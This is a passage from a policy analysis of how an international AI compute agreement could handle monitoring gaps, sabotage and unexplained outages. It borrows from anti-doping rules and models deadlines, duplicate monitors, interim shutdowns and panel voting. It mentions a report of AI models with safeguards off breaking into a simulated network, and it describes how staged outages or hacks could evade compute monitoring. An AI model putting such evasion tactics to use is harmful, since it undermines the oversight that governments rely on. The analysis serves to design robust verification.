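which is true whenever p is below one third. Under a shutdown rule, the saboteur gains only the temporary loss of a competitor's data centre. If that is worth 1, sabotage pays when p is below one seventh. Under an evidence rule the gain might be 0.3, and sabotage would pay only if investigators traced fewer than about 5% of attacks. The numbers are invented, but a larger automatic penalty makes sabotage more attractive whatever they are.

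*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, reports that two AI models with their safeguards off broke into the institute's hardest simulated network in every completed run, without human help. A skilled attack on a monitor may therefore soon reveal little about who was behind it. A third country that wanted the agreement to fail could attack monitors on both sides and leave each government to blame the other.

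A cheating government could also attack its own monitor and claim to be the victim. Scher and Thiergart assume that states might spend billions of dollars to defeat verification, and a staged hack would probably cost much less. The agreement therefore cannot excuse every unexplained attack. It could leave blame undecided but require the government to preserve the damaged device, let experts from both sides examine it and install a replacement within hours. A rival would then gain little by sabotage, and a government that staged an attack would escape monitoring only until the replacement worked.

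### What anti-doping law does about missed tests

Anti-doping rules in sport already treat refusal, tampering and missed tests differently. The World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) sets these rules, and the next edition, its *2027 World Anti-Doping Code* (2026), takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Bird & Bird's *The 2027 World Anti-Doping Code*. Some athletes must keep testers informed of their whereabouts. A "whereabouts failure" is a missed test or a failure to file this information properly.

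| Conduct | When it becomes a violation | Usual ban | With mitigating circumstances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing a test without compelling justification | At once | Four years | Two to four years |
| Tampering with a test | At once | Four years | Two to four years |
| Whereabouts failures | After three in twelve months | Two years | One to two years |

None of these violations requires proof that the athlete took a banned substance. Refusing a test carries the same four-year ban as intentional doping with the more serious substances. The law firm Mills & Reeve reported that the ban for refusing rose in 2015 from two years to as many as four, alongside the ban for doping. Keeping the two bans equal makes sense, because otherwise an athlete who had doped would do better to refuse the test. An AI compute agreement would have the same problem if it punished refusing an inspection more lightly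 than carrying out a forbidden run.

The rules are more lenient about missed tests because honest people forget appointments. Until 2015 the three failures were counted over 18 months, according to UKAD (2019), the British anti-doping agency. WADA's *Significant Changes Between the 2009 Code And the 2015 Code, Version 4.0* gives two reasons for shortening the period to 12 months. That is ample time to catch someone who is avoiding tests, and the change makes a ban less likely for an athlete who is merely careless with paperwork.

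A calculation supports the second reason better than the first. Suppose a careless athlete averages one failure every two years, an evader averages four a year, and failures occur at random. Shortening the period from 18 months to 12 reduces the careless athlete's chance of three failures from 4% to 1.4%, but it also reduces the evader's from 94% to 76%.

The code has other ways to separate carelessness from evasion. An athlete cannot get the ban reduced below two years if a pattern of last-minute changes raises a serious suspicion of avoiding tests. If an athlete shows that a tester's mistake could reasonably have caused a missed test, the burden of proof moves to the anti-doping organisation, which has to prove that the mistake was not the cause. An AI compute agreement could copy this for equipment that belongs to the inspectors. If a faulty software update from the inspectors could have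 stopped the cameras, the inspectors would have to rule that out as the cause before blaming the operator.

Athletes and sports bodies have complained that the system can be too harsh. During the 2015 revision, several of those consulted wanted the code to mention proportionality and human rights. WADA added both, and took advice from Jean-Paul Costa, a former president of the European Court of Human Rights. A comment in the 2027 code records the objection that a standard ban does more damage in sports where careers are short. Similarly, a month's shutdown would hurt a country with one large data centre much more than a country with fifty.

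A three-failure limit would not work for AI chips. In the earlier example with 20,000 monitoring devices, an honest country expected ten innocent failures a year, so it would almost certainly reach three. To keep the risk of a false finding below 1%, the limit would have to be 19. A cheater could then stage 18 outages a year without penalty. If each lasted seven hours, the hypothetical data centre would have time for almost twice the capped amount of training. Adding up the unverified chip-hours would be safer than counting failures.

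Anti-doping law also has two advantages that an AI compute agreement would lack. A tester who misses an athlete one day can take a sample the next, when some drugs will still be detectable. Athletes who reject the rules cannot go on competing, while a country that left the agreement might keep its chips.

### Deadlines and the duty to report

A short deadline for explaining a gap leads to false findings, but a long one may give a cheater time. Suppose there are 100 innocent losses a year and nobody can ever explain two of them, as in the earlier base-rate example. Among the other 98, the number still unexplained halves every three and a half days.

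| Deadline | Innocent parties that miss it each year | Training the site could do if monitoring stayed off |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 82 | A third of the cap |
| 7 days | 27 | 2.4 times the cap |
| 14 days | 8 | 4.8 times the cap |
| 30 days | 2 | 10 times the cap |

Extending the deadline beyond 30 days would help almost nobody, because the two remaining parties have no records to find.

The last column applies only while monitoring is off, so the agreement should set two deadlines. The operator could have a few hours to restore monitoring and 30 days to explain the gap. The longer deadline would then give a cheater no more unmonitored computing, but it would leave time to forge records or use an already trained model. To make forgery harder, inspectors could copy the surviving logs on the first day. Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors should be able to get from an airport with scheduled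 international flights to any large cluster within 12 hours. The hypothetical data centre could do about 17% of the capped amount of training in that time.

Both deadlines depend on someone reporting the loss. If inspectors visited once a month and nobody had to report faults, a gap would last 15 days on average before they discovered it, long enough to do five times the computation the cap allows. If operators had to report within two hours, an honest operator would disclose the gap before even 3% of that allowance could be used. A cheater could report a staged power cut just as quickly, so a prompt report is weak evidence of innocence. But if a cheater stayed silent, inspectors could use the monitor's own clock to prove a breach of the reporting duty. Night staff will sometimes miss a real fault for several hours, so a first late report should count as a minor breach at most.

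### Duplicate monitors and interim shutdown

A second monitor prevents many gaps. If it covers everything the first one does, and one innocent failure in ten disables both, the 100 innocent losses a year fall to ten. Most of those ten would come from shared causes such as power cuts, so separate power supplies would reduce them further. The disadvantages are extra equipment to maintain and a second device that could leak secrets.

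Each country could build one of the two monitors, so neither would have to trust the other's. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to record the data going in and out of a cluster without a processor that both sides trust. The method provides raw evidence of how the chips were used but does not detect undeclared chips. Baker and colleagues expect that cheaters will be able to evade checks on and near the chips until research makes substantial progress, so two different designs are safer than two copies of one.

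If both monitors fail, an interim shutdown limits what a cheater can do during the repairs. The shutdown need not be immediate. If the agreement tolerated unverified computing up to a tenth of the cap, a site with 100,000 chips would have to switch off after seven hours, but a site with 5,000 chips could continue for nearly six days. Inspectors would have to add up the gaps at all of a country's sites, since ten gaps of a tenth of the cap each would be enough for a forbidden run.

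An interim shutdown costs innocent operators money, even though it is not an accusation. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, a day's shutdown would cost the hypothetical data centre $4.8 million. It would also interrupt customers' work and erase the chips' working memory, which might have helped to clear the operator. Inspectors should therefore copy what they need before the chips are switched off. A milder order could leave the chips on but slow the connections between them enough to prevent large training runs.

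The order should also expire unless someone renews it. The institute's draft offers a model: in an emergency, the head of the technical body can tighten some limits immediately, but only for 30 days without the council's approval. Under the same 30-day limit, a mistaken shutdown could cost the operator up to $144 million. If the accused country could veto a renewal, a cheater would get its chips back after a month.

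### Who decides, and whether the accused votes

The IAEA's Board took 51 days to rule on North Korea in 1993, which would be far too slow for a case involving AI chips. Technical staff could establish within hours that a monitor had stopped or that guards had turned away an inspector. They could then order an interim shutdown, and governments could decide on penalties later.

Choosing who should judge what an unexplained gap means is harder, because a council of two cannot decide fairly with or without the accused country's vote. Scher and colleagues avoid a similar problem with challenge inspections by requiring both the inspected country and the country that requested the inspection to approve the inspectors. Countries could choose a panel of judges the same way, but they should do it before any dispute so that an accused country cannot stall by rejecting every name.

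The number of votes needed for a finding matters a great deal. Suppose a panel has seven members who make mistakes independently, and each has a 20% chance of mistaking an innocent party for a cheater and a 70% chance of recognising a real one.

| Votes needed | Innocent parties found in breach | Cheaters found in breach |
|---|---|---|
| 4 of 7 | 3.3% | 87% |
| 5 of 7 | 0.5% | 65% |
| 6 of 7 | 0.04% | 33% |

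If the accused country held one of the seven seats and always voted for itself, a four-vote majority would still catch 74% of cheaters and condemn 1.7% of innocent parties. Giving the accused an ordinary vote therefore does limited harm, but giving it a veto would block every finding against it. Real panels would probably do worse than the panels in the table, because members who see the same misleading evidence tend to make the same mistake.

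### Matching the response to the evidence

A board can respond to an unexplained loss without either clearing the party or declaring a forbidden run. In the base-rate example, where such a loss meant a 29% chance of cheating, the board could order extra inspections, and limit chip purchases if the evidence became stronger. It could reserve a finding of a forbidden run for cases that met a standard like the one in WADA's code, which requires more than a balance of probabilities but less than proof beyond reasonable doubt.

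Mild responses spare innocent parties but may not deter cheating. Suppose, as before, that a state gains 4 from an undetected violation and loses 6 from a proven one. Suppose also that every violation the inspectors fail to prove ends up as an unexplained loss, and that the board's response to such a loss harms the state by m. If q is the share of violations that inspectors prove, and false alarms are rare enough to ignore, cheating does not pay when

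6q > (4 − m)(1 − q)

The share of violations that inspectors have to prove falls from 40% to about 37% if the response harms the state by 0.5, and to 25% if it harms the state by 2. But the response would do the same harm to the two innocent parties a year that cannot explain their losses, so raising it from 0.5 to 2 would quadruple the harm to them.

The agreement could ease this trade-off by punishing deliberate obstruction separately. A government that destroyed its logs or refused every safe way of checking would face a penalty as heavy as the one for a forbidden run, so a cheater could not get milder treatment by destroying evidence. The milder responses would then apply mainly to losses that nobody could show were deliberate. Those responses could become stricter after repeated losses at the same site, unless the losses had a common innocent cause, such as an unreliable power supply.
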